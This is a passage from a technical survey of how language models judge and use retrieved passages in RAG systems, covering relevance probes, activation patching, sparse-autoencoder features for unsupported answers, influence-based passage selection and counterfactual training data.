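| Llama3.1-8B | 0.346 | 0.185 | 0.248 | 0.168 |
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 0.379 | 0.241 | 0.237 | 0.165 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.331 | 0.193 | 0.237 | 0.182 |

The probes beat five of the six models with the looser cut-off, which counts on-topic passages without an answer as relevant, and three with the stricter one.

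The three models that lost both times gave high grades far too often. Aya-Expanse-8B gave the top grade to 37.0% of passages, while the assessors gave it to 5.7%. Bernardelle and colleagues suggest that such a model contains a better estimate of relevance than its grades reflect. But the probes were trained on the assessors' labels and the models were not, so some of the probes' advantage may come from learning how often assessors call a passage relevant.

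The stricter cut-off does not show that the probes detect answers, because 7,780 of the 9,720 passages it counts as irrelevant have nothing to do with the query. Based on the number of passages in each grade, a detector that identified those 7,780 perfectly and called the rest relevant, with no information about answers, would have a κ of 0.54 with the stricter labels, compared with 0.32 for the best probe.

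In a second dataset of 3,500 pairs of queries and Wikipedia passages in seven languages, probes trained on one language also worked on others, though less well. This is some evidence against the simpler explanation that the probes rely on shared spelling, because several of the languages use different scripts. But a probe might be detecting that a question and a passage have the same topic, which could also explain why it works across languages.

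### Keeping the topic fixed

One way to check whether a probe detects answers rather than topics is to train and test it only on passages about the right topic. With TREC's grades, the probe would have to distinguish grade 1 from grades 2 and 3. Passages that answer the query could still be longer or more detailed, so the probe might detect those features instead.

Using pairs of nearly identical passages removes most of these differences. A researcher could compare Passage A with two copies, one without the words "in 1931" and one without "across the lake". The second deletion is a sham edit, which removes words but leaves the opening date in place. If the probe's score falls only when the date is missing, the probe is responding to the date. If the score falls about equally after both edits, the probe may just be responding to missing words.

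Another method keeps the passage and changes the question. Passage B doesn't answer "When did the Tarn Bridge open?", but it does answer "When did the council close the Tarn Bridge to lorries?" Both questions are about the same bridge, so a probe that detects only the topic would give B the same score for each.

*Same Evidence, Different Target* (Kong and Li, 2026) uses this design with questions about research studies. In one example, the evidence is that two groups of schools had similar trends in sixth-grade mathematics before a program began. This supports an assumption needed to estimate the program's effect on sixth-grade mathematics, so the correct label is "Favors". When the question is about ninth-grade mathematics, the same text doesn't help, and the correct label is "Wrong Target".

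The test has 49 such pairs, and a probe gets credit for a pair only if it labels both prompts correctly. Kong and Li trained their probes on 144 other prompts, using the second-to-last layer's vector at the last token. The probes got 18 to 21 pairs right, depending on the model. The probe for Qwen2.5-7B got 21 right, whether or not its training examples included the type of study being tested.

To check for shortcuts, the researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B prompts with a part missing. The probe got no pairs right without the evidence. It also got none right from the evidence alone, but that was inevitable because the two prompts in each pair were then identical. Choosing the model's highest-scoring answer option got four pairs right. A classifier trained on the model's scores for the options got eight, so learning to interpret those scores doesn't fully explain the probe's advantage.

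These results are better evidence than ordinary relevance labels that a model's activations reflect how a text bears on a particular question. The probes still failed on more than half of the pairs. Kong and Li also note that their analysis does not show that a model uses this information when it writes an answer.

### Activation patching

To test whether a model uses an activation, researchers can change it and see what happens to the output. In activation patching, they replace an activation with one from another run of the same model. Here is a made-up run in which a model has to say whether a passage answers the question about the bridge's opening:

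1. The model receives Passage A and answers "yes". Its score for "yes" is 4 points higher than its score for "no". The researcher saves the activations.
2. The model receives Passage B and answers "no". The score for "yes" is now 2 points lower, a difference of −2.
3. The model receives Passage B again, but the researcher replaces one activation, such as the output of layer 15 at the last token, with the saved one from Passage A. The difference between the scores rises to 1.

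The indirect effect is the share of the original gap that the replacement restores:

indirect effect = (patched − B) / (A − B) = (1 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 0.5

An effect of 0 would mean the replacement changed nothing, and an effect of 1 would mean it fully restored the result for Passage A.

In *How do Large Language Models Understand Relevance?*, Liu, Mao and Wen (2025) ran this kind of test on Llama-3.1-8B. They used 100 queries from MS MARCO, each with one passage that people had marked relevant and another from BM25's top 100 results. They measured the effects of each layer's attention heads, which move information between tokens, and its feed-forward network, which processes each token separately.

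In early layers, replacing activations at the passage's tokens had the largest effects. In the middle layers, the instruction's tokens mattered more, and from layer 15 onwards most of the effect was at the last token. We would expect this order if the model first processes the passage, then combines it with the task, and finally prepares its reply. The early effects are unsurprising because activations there still largely represent the words themselves, so replacing them is close to replacing the passage.

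The researchers also switched off the twenty heads with the largest effects for each part of the prompt by setting their outputs to average values. They measured accuracy by F1, for which guessing would give 0.5 here, and reranking by NDCG@10, which rates the order of the top ten results from 0 to 1.

| Heads switched off | Yes-or-no judgments (F1) | Reranking (NDCG@10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 0.62 |
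| 80 chosen at random | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| Top 20 for the passage | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Top 20 for the query | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Top 20 for the instruction | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Top 20 for the last token | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| All four groups | 0.47 | 0.51 |

The results scored 0.51 before reranking, so reranking with these 80 heads switched off did not improve them. Switching off 80 random heads out of the model's 1,024 did little harm, which is good evidence that the selected heads matter for these tasks. But the largest loss came from switching off the heads for the last token, and Liu and colleagues found that some of these control the output format. One directly raises the score for "yes" or "no". Without these heads, the model may still distinguish relevant passages but be unable to output the result.

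The experiment also can't separate topic from answer, because the two passages differ in both. An activation that restores "yes" might carry the answer, a closer match to the topic, or some quality of the writing. Liu and colleagues replaced whole passages because they thought changing a few words wouldn't alter relevance, but a few words can be enough when the question has a short factual answer. Changing "opened" to "closed" in Passage A removes the answer, and patching between the two versions would show which activations depend on that word.

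Passages A and D differ only in the year, so they would make a good pair for testing a reader. The researcher would compare the scores for "1931" and "1954" instead of those for "yes" and "no". An activation that switched the answer from one year to the other would therefore have to carry information about the date.

### A reranker that resembles keyword search

The keyword-search formula BM25 adds up a contribution from each query word:

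BM25(q, p) = Σₜ IDF(t) × fₜ(k + 1) / (fₜ + k(1 − b + b|p|/L))

Here fₜ is the number of times word t appears in the passage, |p| is the passage's length and L is the average passage length. IDF, or inverse document frequency, is higher for rarer words, so "Tarn" counts for more than "open". The constants k and b control the effects of repetition and length. In a passage of average length with k = 1.2, one occurrence multiplies a word's IDF by 1, two by about 1.38 and three by about 1.57, so each repetition adds less. The formula doesn't account for whether the passage answers the query.

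*Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25* (Lu, Chen and Eickhoff, 2025) reports similar calculations in a small cross-encoder (the usual kind of reranker) trained on MS MARCO.

Path patching tests one connection at a time. The researcher changes the output of one head, lets a single later component respond to the change, and holds everything else at its original values. Repeating this backwards from the final score shows which heads pass information to which others.

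The researchers made pairs of passages that differed in how well they matched the query's words. They took sentences such as "Quebec is a small city in Canada." and added a word that contributed no new fact, either "Quebec", which was in the query, or "Toronto", a related word.

They traced the effects through several parts of the model:

- Thirteen heads in the first nine layers link the query's words to identical or similar words in the passage. Their outputs also reflect repetition and passage length.
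- The model's starting vectors for words contain a number that is closely related to rarity. It has a correlation of −0.71 with IDF.
- Four heads in a later layer collect the matches. Three of them focus more on the query's rarer words.

The same four heads passed on the effect of the added word whether it was an exact repetition or a related word, and their relative importance was nearly identical in both cases. This is why Lu and colleagues call the mechanism a semantic version of BM25.

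They also changed the number related to word rarity. When they made "computer" count as rarer, the score of the document "computer computer computer" generally rose, and when they made the word count as more common, the score generally fell. This is evidence that the reranker uses the number.

A simple formula built from these parts predicted the reranker's scores well on 12 other collections. Its median correlation with those scores was 0.84, compared with 0.46 for ordinary BM25, so it accounts for roughly 70% of their variation. The formula ranked documents less well than the reranker, with an average NDCG@10 of 0.45 compared with 0.51, but better than a formula with random inputs, which scored 0.35.

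This study gives clearer evidence about topic than patching whole passages does. Adding "Quebec" to the end of a passage provides no new answer, yet a mechanism in the reranker raises the score. The same mechanism could favor Passage B, which repeats nearly all the question's words. The match with "Toronto" may also be a weakness, because a passage about Toronto is a poor source for a question about Quebec.

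The result doesn't show that the reranker ignores answers, because the researchers chose passage pairs that would reveal word matching and traced only attention heads. They say feed-forward networks or knowledge from earlier training may explain some of the remaining variation. Pairs of passages that differ only in that one answers the query and the other doesn't could reveal a separate mechanism for answers, if there is one.

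### How passages change a reader's activations

Judging relevance and answering a question are different tasks, so the results for rankers and judges may not apply to readers. Yeh and Li examined three reader models directly with relevant, distracting and random documents. They compared each model's final activation at the last token of the prompt with its activation for the question alone.

Relevant documents moved this vector relatively little. Random documents often moved it furthest, and the models abstained much more often when it had moved far. These large movements were mostly absent in the base versions of the models. The table gives the percentage of trivia questions on which Gemma3-27B abstained. "Easy" questions are those it could answer without a document.

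| Document | Base model, easy | Base model, hard | Instruction-trained, easy | Instruction-trained, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 3.4 | 11.9 | 3.1 | 7.0 |
| Distracting | 4.7 | 12.8 | 61.8 | 74.2 |
| Random | 3.8 | 19.0 | 97.6 | 98.1 |

Yeh and Li interpret this to mean that models recognize uninformative text and switch to refusing, and that instruction training strengthens this behavior. The figures fit that explanation but don't show that the movement causes the refusal. This vector determines the model's first word, so it has to differ when the model is about to write "I cannot tell" instead of "1931". A large movement may therefore only reflect the upcoming refusal.

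An intervention could test whether a relevance signal drives the answer. A researcher could take a vector from a middle layer when the model is given only the question, insert it when the model is given a random document, and check whether the model starts to answer. Yeh and Li did not intervene on the activations, so their evidence is correlational.

How far a document moves a model's representation is also a poor measure of how much it influences the answer. Yeh and Li conclude that relevant documents often fail to change the representation enough to help with hard questions, meaning those the model didn't answer correctly without a document. But with a relevant document, the instruction-trained Gemma answered 65.2% of the hard trivia questions correctly, even though its representation moved only a little. Switching from one date to another may take a much smaller change than switching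 from an answer to a refusal.

Adding three distractors to a relevant document moved the vector only slightly, but Gemma's accuracy on the hard questions fell from 65.2% to 57.1%. A plot of the main differences between vectors can therefore miss changes that affect whether the answer is right.

In Llama4-17B, the vectors for random documents had separated from the rest by layer 23. Those for relevant and distracting documents overlapped until around layer 35 and were still not fully separate at the final layer. The model's activations reflected whether a document was on topic in earlier layers, and more clearly, than whether it contained the answer. This agrees with the finding that distractors mislead readers more than random text does.

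In later layers, the vectors for relevant documents also moved closer to those for the question alone. Yeh and Li infer that these layers give more weight to parametric knowledge. But if the model gives the same answer with and without the document, the vectors should become similar near the output wherever the answer came from. Yeh and Li cite a 2024 study in which Wadhwa and colleagues probed models' activations and found that the models strongly tended to answer only from the context when it included a relevant document. The two conclusions are hard to reconcile, and comparing vectors can't show which source a particular answer came from.

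Yang and colleagues also analyzed the model's attention in their SURE study, with 50 cases in each group, and reported a difference with a p-value of 0.046. This is just under the usual 0.05 threshold, and a larger sample could easily give a different result. Even a reliable difference would be only an association, since they did not change the attention to see whether the answers changed.

### Features that respond to unsupported answers

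Relevance concerns how a passage relates to a question, but a model must also keep its answer consistent with the passage. Xiong, He and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for activations that reveal when a model fails to do this. Their method, RAGLens, detects answers that contradict the supplied text or add information that isn't in it.

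Single numbers in an activation are hard to interpret, because each one usually responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites the activation as a much longer list of numbers, called features, most of which are zero for any given token. In a common form, it computes

z = ReLU(Wh + c)

ĥ = Vz + d

where h is the activation, z is the list of features and ĥ is an attempt to rebuild h from them. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W, V, c and d so that ĥ is close to h while few features are active. Many of the resulting features respond to a recognizable kind of content, such as dates, although some remain hard to interpret.

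RAGLens records the highest value that each feature reaches anywhere in an answer. It then selects the 1,000 features that carry the most information about whether people marked the answer as unsupported, and combines them into a score. On a set of answers by Llama2-7B, the score had an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.75 for the best other method tested.

Like a probe, the detector can learn features specific to its training data. A version for Llama2-7B trained on one set of summaries had an AUC of 0.83 on similar summaries but only 0.53, barely better than guessing, on a broader set of tasks. A version trained on the broader set carried over much better, with an AUC of 0.88 on that set and 0.80 on the summaries.

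Xiong and colleagues tested what one feature responds to by editing the source while keeping the model's answer fixed. A news article mentioned "January 1" without a year, and the model's summary gave the date as January 1, 2021. A feature associated with unsupported numbers was highly active at that point. Its activation fell sharply when the researchers added 2021 to the article and stayed high when they added 2023, so the feature was not responding to the number in the summary alone. This test measures how a content edit changes an activation, though the researchers tried it on only a few selected examples.

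Researchers also changed features directly while a model was writing. One feature in Llama3.1-8B becomes active just before unsupported numbers and dates. In one example, the model had written "at the age of", but the source didn't give the person's age. In another, the source gave no release date.

| Value the researchers gave the feature | The model's next words: age | The model's next words: release date |
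|---|---|---|
| −20 | "30" | "2016" |
| 0 | "25" | "the future" |
| 20 | "an unspecified age" | "an unspecified time frame" |

Raising the feature's activation stopped the model from inventing a number, even though the feature is usually active before invented numbers. It therefore seems more like a warning of the error than a cause. Xiong and colleagues suggest that it reflects the model's awareness that a detail may be unsupported. When the model invents a number anyway, the warning may be too weak to change the output.

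In a second case study, the source listed a restaurant's Monday hours as "0:0-0:0", but Llama2-13B invented opening hours. Raising another feature made the model copy the listed hours. In another sentence, the same change only replaced "on Mondays" with "on holidays", which is not obviously better supported.

These interventions show that the features can affect what a model writes, which the detector's accuracy alone could not show. But they are a few chosen examples, and they lack a sham control, such as setting an unrelated feature to the same large value. Without one, it is unclear how much of the effect is specific to these features.

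Xiong and colleagues also report that some features become active only when the model is writing the unsupported word or afterward, which is too late to prevent the error. The distance between the feature's activity and the error varies. They conclude that changing features can work in some situations but isn't a general remedy. In their main method, they instead tell the model in words that its draft contains unsupported content and ask it to revise.

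## Can passages be selected by their effect on the answer?

Changing a model's activations has worked only in some situations, but anyone who runs a RAG system can change which passages the model reads. Retrievers and rerankers mostly choose passages that resemble the question, as Passage B does closely. Some newer methods instead test whether the model answers better with a passage than without it. The result depends on the particular model, so it differs from both relevance and usefulness to the person searching.

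### The influence value of a passage

Deng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Guided Context Selection for Effective Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, define the influence value of passage i in a set of retrieved passages C as

φᵢ = v(C) − v(C without passage i)

where v measures how well the reader does with a set of passages. For a short answer, v is roughly the log-probability that the reader gives to the correct answer. The formula is therefore a leave-one-out score with the correct answer in place of the answer the model gave.

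This matters when the model is wrong. Suppose a reader gets Passages A and B and replies that the bridge opened in 1978. With made-up probabilities, the influence values are:

| Passage removed | Probability of "1931" | Influence value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | |
| A | 0.05 | 2.08 |
| B | 0.85 | −0.75 |

Passage B would get a high leave-one-out score for the reply "1978", but its influence value is negative because it made the right answer less likely.

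Deng and colleagues keep every passage with a positive value and drop the rest, so nobody has to choose the number of passages in advance. Finding the exact best set would mean trying every combination, so they assume that the passages' influences add up, which makes the best set all the passages with positive values. Repeated facts break this assumption, so they first remove passages with the same meaning. A long history of the lake that mentions 1931 would probably not be removed as a duplicate of Passage A, and both passages could then get values close to zero.

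In one of the paper's examples, the question is when Toyota first came to the United States, and the accepted answer is 1957. Given all four retrieved passages, Llama3-8B answered "May 1953", the date one passage gives for the arrival of five Land Cruisers in El Salvador. That passage had a value of −0.19, and the passage with the right year had a value of 1.01. Given only the passage with the right year, the model answered correctly. Another passage, which dates Toyota's first export to the United States to 1958, had a value of −0.14. This passage is on topic, but the method treats evidence as harmful whenever it conflicts with the accepted answer.

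### Predicting influence without the answer

Nobody has the correct answer when a real question arrives. The reader's confidence is a poor substitute, since a reader that confidently answers 1978 would give B a high value. Computing the values also takes an extra run of the reader for each passage. Deng and colleagues therefore train a small model to predict the values. It reads the question with each passage separately, compares the passages, and gives each a score. They tried two ways of training it.

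In supervised training, the predictor learns to reproduce the true values, which are computed for questions with known answers. About 78% of the passages for Natural Questions had values within 0.1 of zero, on a scale from −1 to 1, so a predictor could do fairly well by always predicting zero. To prevent this, the training set leaves out many of the uninformative examples and adds new examples made by mixing passages from different questions. A helpful passage should have a high value among passages on other topics, and a low value when the question is about something else.

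In end-to-end training, the predictor's scores determine which passages stay in the reader's prompt. Training rewards the predictor if the reader can answer correctly from the passages that remain, and penalizes it if the reader can still answer correctly from the removed ones. The selected passages should therefore be sufficient and necessary for the right answer.

Removing the mixed examples from supervised training lowered accuracy on Natural Questions from 42.5% to 37.7%. But like random negatives in retriever training, these examples do little to teach the predictor the difference between A and B. The predictor also can't easily separate A from D, which differ only in the year. It would need to have the true date in its weights or find other passages that agree with A.

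Deng and colleagues tested the method on eight tasks. These are the results with Llama3-8B as the reader. Scores are out of 100, and the metric depends on the task. The reranker column uses an ordinary reranker's top five passages, and the last column uses the true influence values, which require knowing the correct answers.

| Task | No passages | All ten passages | Reranker | Predicted influence (supervised) | True influence |
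|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 20.6 | 37.0 | 39.1 | 42.5 | 45.8 |
| TriviaQA | 52.9 | 62.4 | 64.2 | 69.6 | 72.0 |
| WebQA | 16.4 | 18.2 | 18.9 | 24.8 | 27.8 |
| HotpotQA | 24.3 | 41.0 | 42.0 | 47.5 | 48.3 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 23.5 | 24.4 | 25.9 | 26.0 | 30.7 |
| FEVER (checking claims) | 71.5 | 90.8 | 90.6 | 91.4 | 94.6 |
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | 30.1 | 27.1 | 28.6 | 31.0 | 32.1 |
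| ASQA (long answers) | 31.3 | 34.7 | 34.0 | 34.8 | 35.7 |

The predictor beat the reranker on every task, though by only 0.05 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The paper's headline average improvement of 15% appears to be a relative gain averaged over several competing methods, some of them weak. Against the strongest competitor on each task, the better of the two predictors won 12 of 16 comparisons across two readers, by at most 5.4 points. This is a real improvement for such a small component. The predictor also made the system faster, because the reader had fewer passages to process.

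### Passages that withstand a misleading question

Influence values depend on the wording of the question, and people often build their mistakes into a question. Someone who asks "How does shark cartilage stop tumors?" will retrieve pages that share the false assumption. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Relevance*, propose choosing passages that lead the reader to the right answer even when the question is misleading. They call the method CoRM-RAG, for counterfactual risk minimization. For a passage d, a question x and its correct answer y, they define

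U(d, x) = E_δ [ 1 if M(x ⊕ δ, d) = y, otherwise 0 ]

Here δ is a change to the question, x ⊕ δ is the changed question, and M is the reader's answer. U is the share of changed questions that the reader answers correctly with a given passage, so maximizing U minimizes the risk of a wrong answer, 1 − U. If the reader answers four of five changed questions correctly with Passage A, U is 0.8.

A language model writes the changes, which are of three kinds. The examples about the bridge are invented.

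| Change | What it adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False premise | A wrong answer as a background assumption | "At the 1940 opening of the Tarn Bridge, what year was it?" |
| Confirmation bias | Another false belief about the topic | "As the oldest bridge in the country, when did the Tarn Bridge open?" |
| Distraction | A sentence on an unrelated subject | "When did the Tarn Bridge open? An octopus has three hearts." |

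Running the reader on every version of a question for every passage would be too slow when the system is in use, so Liu and colleagues do it in advance for about 10,000 questions, with five changes to each, and train a reranker to predict the scores. The reranker's negative examples come from searches with the changed questions, which return the passages a mistaken user would get.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers with Qwen3-8B as the reader. The changed questions are 3,610 items from Natural Questions, and TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions.

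| How the system ranked passages | Natural Questions | Changed questions | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever alone | 45.8 | 39.5 | 34.9 |
| Reranker trained on MS MARCO | 46.1 | 40.9 | 35.5 |
| Ordinary reranker trained on the changed questions | 54.3 | 48.0 | 45.8 |
| GPT-4o as the reranker | 54.5 | 51.0 | 46.5 |
| CoRM-RAG | 53.9 | 52.6 | 47.0 |

CoRM-RAG scored 11.7 points higher than the MS MARCO reranker on the changed questions. An ordinary reranker trained on CoRM-RAG's data gained 7.1 of those points, so most of the improvement seems to come from the data and the rest from the new training objective. CoRM-RAG's lead over GPT-4o is small enough that some of it could be chance, but CoRM-RAG was faster, taking about a fifth of a second per question while GPT-4o took about 20 seconds.

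The test used the same three kinds of change as the training, although a different model wrote them. When the researchers left false premises out of the training, accuracy on questions containing them fell from 50.2% to 45.4%. Training on the other two kinds did not make up for the missing one, so accuracy might also be lower on a fourth kind of mistake. On TruthfulQA, whose misconceptions the researchers did not write, the lead over the ordinary reranker with the same data was only 1.2 points.

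The system can also use the predicted score to decide when to abstain. Accuracy on the changed questions rose from 52.6% to 62.0% when the system declined the lowest-scoring fifth of the questions, and to 78.0% when it declined the lowest-scoring half.

### Ranking memories by their stability

CoRM-RAG rewrites the question in words, while another approach shifts the question's vector and checks which results keep their place. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) applies the vector approach to agents, models that work through a task in many steps and store notes for later. On a set of household tasks, one memory system raised a Qwen model's accuracy from 51.9% to 76.3%, but it also raised the rate at which the model followed one type of spurious pattern from 10.6% to 39.5%. For example, when a task involves heating food, the agent retrieves notes that mention a microwave, and the right action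 is also to go to the microwave. The agent may then go there whenever a note mentions one.

The paper's method, CAMEL, divides the agent's work into steps, and everything the agent writes during one step shares a context, such as the room it is in. CAMEL subtracts the average vector of the step's notes from each note, which should remove the shared context. At retrieval it looks for directions in the vector space along which notes differ more between steps than within them, and assumes that these carry no causal content. It then shifts the question's vector q along such a direction v by an amount δ. If h is a note's vector and the score is a dot product, the new score is

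(q + δv) · h = q · h + δ(v · h)

Suppose δ is 2 and two notes score 1.2 and 1.1. If v · h is 0.7 for the first note and 0.1 for the second, the shift changes their scores by 1.4 and 0.2. For each note, CAMEL takes the median size of v · h across directions, then ranks the notes from smallest median to largest.

The last term of the formula does not include the question, so a note's stability is the same for every question as long as the directions stay the same. The question determines which notes the system retrieves, but CAMEL then orders those notes regardless of how well each one matches the question.

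The assumption about directions can fail in two ways. Suppose an agent researches several bridges, one per step. The bridge changes between steps but stays the same within each, so CAMEL would treat its identity as context, even though the answer to a question about the Tarn Bridge depends on which bridge a note describes. Conversely, if some notes within a step are in JSON and others in prose, format varies within the step, and the test would not flag it as spurious.

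CAMEL still did well in the paper's experiments. When it was used with a memory system called G-Memory on the household tasks, accuracy rose from 83.4% to 91.0%. The rate of spurious reasoning fell from 57.6% to 38.3% for patterns whose common cause the memory does not record. However, the benchmark defines its spurious patterns using the same division into steps as CAMEL, which may favor the method. The researchers also attacked CAMEL by spreading misleading evidence over many steps, so that no single average contained much of it. Accuracy fell but stayed above the level without memory. These experiments concern agents' notes, and an ordinary collection of passages has no obvious equivalent of the step structure that CAMEL needs.

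### Evidence for an answer and causes in the world

Two recent papers describe their retrieval as causal but use the word in different senses. *CARA* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses it for evidence whose presence or absence affects how well the system can support an answer. *CausalRAG2* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses it for dependencies and sequences of events that the text describes. For the question about the bridge's opening, the date in Passage A is causal in CARA's sense, while the rust in Passage B is causal only in CausalRAG2's sense.

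CARA searches a graph whose nodes are things such as products, papers or diseases, each with some text. At each hop, a language model gives every neighboring node three scores from 0 to 1: whether adding it would improve the evidence (c), whether removing it would weaken the evidence (e), and whether it continues the current line of search (p). With the published settings, the total is

score = 0.25c + 0.25e + 0.5p

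CARA's scores c and e are a model's estimates of what would happen if the evidence were removed and the reader run again. CARA never runs that test, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the model's biases may affect the scores.

On three sets of questions, CARA ranked a correct node first for 62.4%, 84.9% and 59.5% of the questions, compared with 59.0%, 80.1% and 58.6% for ARK, a similar system without these judgments. Answers improved less, by 0.6 to 1.0 points on a 100-point measure of similarity to reference answers. Removing the module that gives the three scores lowered the share of correct first results by 1.4 to 4.6 points, so the module helps. But removing it also removes an entire round of judging, so the comparison does not show whether the questions about adding and removing evidence matter. A fairer control would keep the round and ask the model only how relevant each node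 is.

CausalRAG2 builds a graph of the things mentioned in a collection and groups them into modules. A language model reads summaries of pairs of modules and adds a link, called a causal gate, where a causal connection seems plausible. These links let the search jump between distant modules. A language model then filters the results, following a prompt to list the most important items for a causal graph and "the least important items as the spurious information".

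On questions about academic papers from five fields, CausalRAG2 scored 0.6 to 3.2 points higher on overlap with the correct answers than the next best system. Its lead was much larger on some ordinary question sets, with 64.8 against 48.7 on HotpotQA and 49.5 against 35.5 on Natural Questions. Many of those questions ask for a name or a date and don't involve causes or effects, so following causes probably doesn't explain the larger leads. In tests of the separate parts, adding only the hierarchy or only the gates helped the system find more of the right evidence but made its answers worse. Adding the filter reversed this loss.

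CARA comes closer to addressing spurious cues because its questions are about what supports the answer. A passage that only shares words with the question should score low on both c and e, but the earlier tests of models as relevance judges give some reason to doubt that the judging model can ignore those words. CausalRAG2's graph addresses a different problem. Its filter may remove some distractors, but the prompt equates "spurious" with "unimportant", so the filtering is close to an ordinary relevance judgment.

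### Does selection inherit the reader's biases?

An influence value measures how much a passage helps a particular reader, so it also reflects that reader's flaws. For the imaginary reader that can use a date only in ordinary prose, Passage A has a high influence value and Passage C has none, so a predictor trained on these values will learn to drop JSON. This won't reduce accuracy with that reader, which couldn't use C anyway. But if the owner later installs a reader that can use JSON, the system will keep discarding evidence that the new reader needs.

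The reader that takes the only year in a passage as its answer causes a worse problem. "The Tarn Bridge Hotel opened in 1931" doesn't give the bridge's opening year, but it makes this reader more likely to answer 1931. The passage gets a positive influence value because the hotel opened in the same year as the bridge. Higher accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a method selects the right passages, since accuracy also rises when the method selects passages that trigger the reader's shortcuts to the correct answer.

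A passage that repeats information the reader model already has presents the opposite problem and gets almost no credit, as with leave-one-out scores. Deng and colleagues consider this an advantage, because such passages take up space without improving the answer. That is reasonable if only the answer matters, but not if the user also needs the evidence to check it.

CoRM-RAG instead scores a passage by the reader's accuracy with it, without subtracting the reader's accuracy without it. A passage can therefore score well by repeating a correct answer that the reader would have given anyway. Passage B can also score well if the reader doesn't use it and answers 1931 from its weights.

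Two checks could reveal inherited biases. The first is to give the selected passages to a different reader. Deng and colleagues used two readers, but they did not test a predictor trained for one reader on the other. Liu and colleagues did run this test with CoRM-RAG, a reranker trained on a Qwen model's answers. Compared with a standard reranker, it improved accuracy on the changed questions by 11.7 points for the Qwen reader, 3.7 for Llama-3-8B and 6.3 for GPT-4o, so some of the benefit carries over. They also ran the second check, which is whether the top passage contains the answer and does not depend on any reader. When at least one candidate passage contained the answer, CoRM-RAG ranked such a passage first for 48.3% of questions, compared with 36.5% for the standard reranker. This suggests that CoRM-RAG does more than find passages that suit Qwen. However, the first check would not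 detect a bias that all three readers share, and a passage about the hotel could pass the second.

The other check is to edit the passages. If a selector gives A and C different scores, it responds to format. If it scores A no higher than a copy of A without "in 1931", it does not respond to the date. Neither Deng and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues made surface edits to passages. CoRM-RAG changes only the question, so a format that helps the reader model will help it on every version of the question, and averaging over those versions will not remove the bias.

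The same averaging could work across versions of the passage. A researcher would rewrite each passage in several formats and styles, run the reader on all of them, and give every version the average score. A and C would then get the same score, even from a reader that can use only prose. However, it is hard to guarantee that the rewrites preserve the facts, and training would require many more runs of the reader. The method also would not help with the hotel example, because a reader that picks the only year in the passage would make the same mistake in every format.

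## Can a model be trained or prompted to rely on the facts?

A selector trained on a reader's answers can learn the reader's shortcuts, so some researchers try to change the reader instead, for example by training it on pairs of passages that differ in one known respect.

### Surface pairs and content pairs

For the question "When did the Tarn Bridge open?", Passages A and C make a surface pair. They state the same facts in different formats, so the right answer to both is 1931. Passages A and D make a content pair. They differ only in the year, so the right answers are 1931 and 1954. Training lowers the loss on both passages of a pair:

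surface pair: L = −log p(1931 | q, A) − log p(1931 | q, C)

content pair: L = −log p(1931 | q, A) − log p(1954 | q, D)

Training on surface pairs alone could produce a reader that ignores its passages, because a reader that always repeats 1931 from its weights has almost no loss on the surface pair. The content pair penalizes that reader. A reader that ignores the passage gives the same probabilities after A as after D, so its lowest possible loss on the content pair is 2 log 2, or about 1.39, which it reaches by giving each year a probability of 0.5. A reader that uses the stated date can get close to 0.

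Content pairs alone have the opposite weakness, because a reader that copies any year it finds gets Passages A and D right. It also gets Passage C right, so adding surface pairs doesn't help. It fails only when the passage has a year but no opening date, as in Passage B, where it should abstain.

| Pair | Right responses | Repeats 1931 from its weights | Takes the only year | Uses the stated date, but only in prose |
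|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 1931, 1931 | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| A and D | 1931, 1954 | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| A and B | 1931, abstain | Fails | Fails | Passes |

Training data therefore needs to include surface edits, edits that change the answer, and edits that remove it. Neeman and colleagues included the last two in the training data for DisentQA.

### Editing text to reverse its label

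Training on text that people have edited to change its label goes back to Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. They paid crowd workers to make positive film reviews negative and negative ones positive, changing only what was necessary. One worker changed "is fantastic" to "is supposed to be fantastic". The workers revised 2,440 reviews, at about five minutes each, and edited sentence pairs from SNLI. The study cost $10,778 in total.

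The edits weaken spurious cues because the workers reverse each review's opinion but leave those cues in place. In the original reviews, the word "horror" was associated with negative opinions. Suppose 80 of 100 reviews containing it are negative. The edited versions add another 100 reviews containing the word, 80 of them positive. The combined set has 100 positive and 100 negative reviews, so "horror" no longer predicts whether a review is positive.

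The table shows accuracy, in percent, for two classifiers: a Bi-LSTM, which is an older kind of network, and BERT.

| Training reviews | Bi-LSTM, original | Bi-LSTM, revised | BERT, original | BERT, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 79.3 | 55.7 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,700 revised | 62.5 | 89.1 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| 3,400, half of each | 81.5 | 92.0 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,400 original | 80.4 | 59.6 | 90.2 | 86.1 |

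Training only on revised reviews gave poor accuracy on the originals, so edited text has misleading patterns of its own. The last row shows that mixing the two kinds helps even without more training data. Replacing half of the 3,400 originals with revised reviews lowered BERT's accuracy on original reviews by 1.7 points and raised it on revised ones by 9.0. It also raised BERT's accuracy on unedited Amazon product reviews from 80.0% to 85.1%.

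The SNLI experiment is closer to question answering because the model has to compare two texts. Workers sometimes kept the second sentence and edited the first so that the correct label changed. The second sentence alone then predicted the label poorly. A classifier that saw only that sentence scored 60.2% on SNLI after training on 8,300 original pairs, and 44.0% after training on the same number of pairs with edited ones included. Changing the facts in a passage while keeping the question should similarly stop a model from learning to answer from the question alone, but Kaushik and colleagues did not test this on question answering.

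### Training on surface pairs

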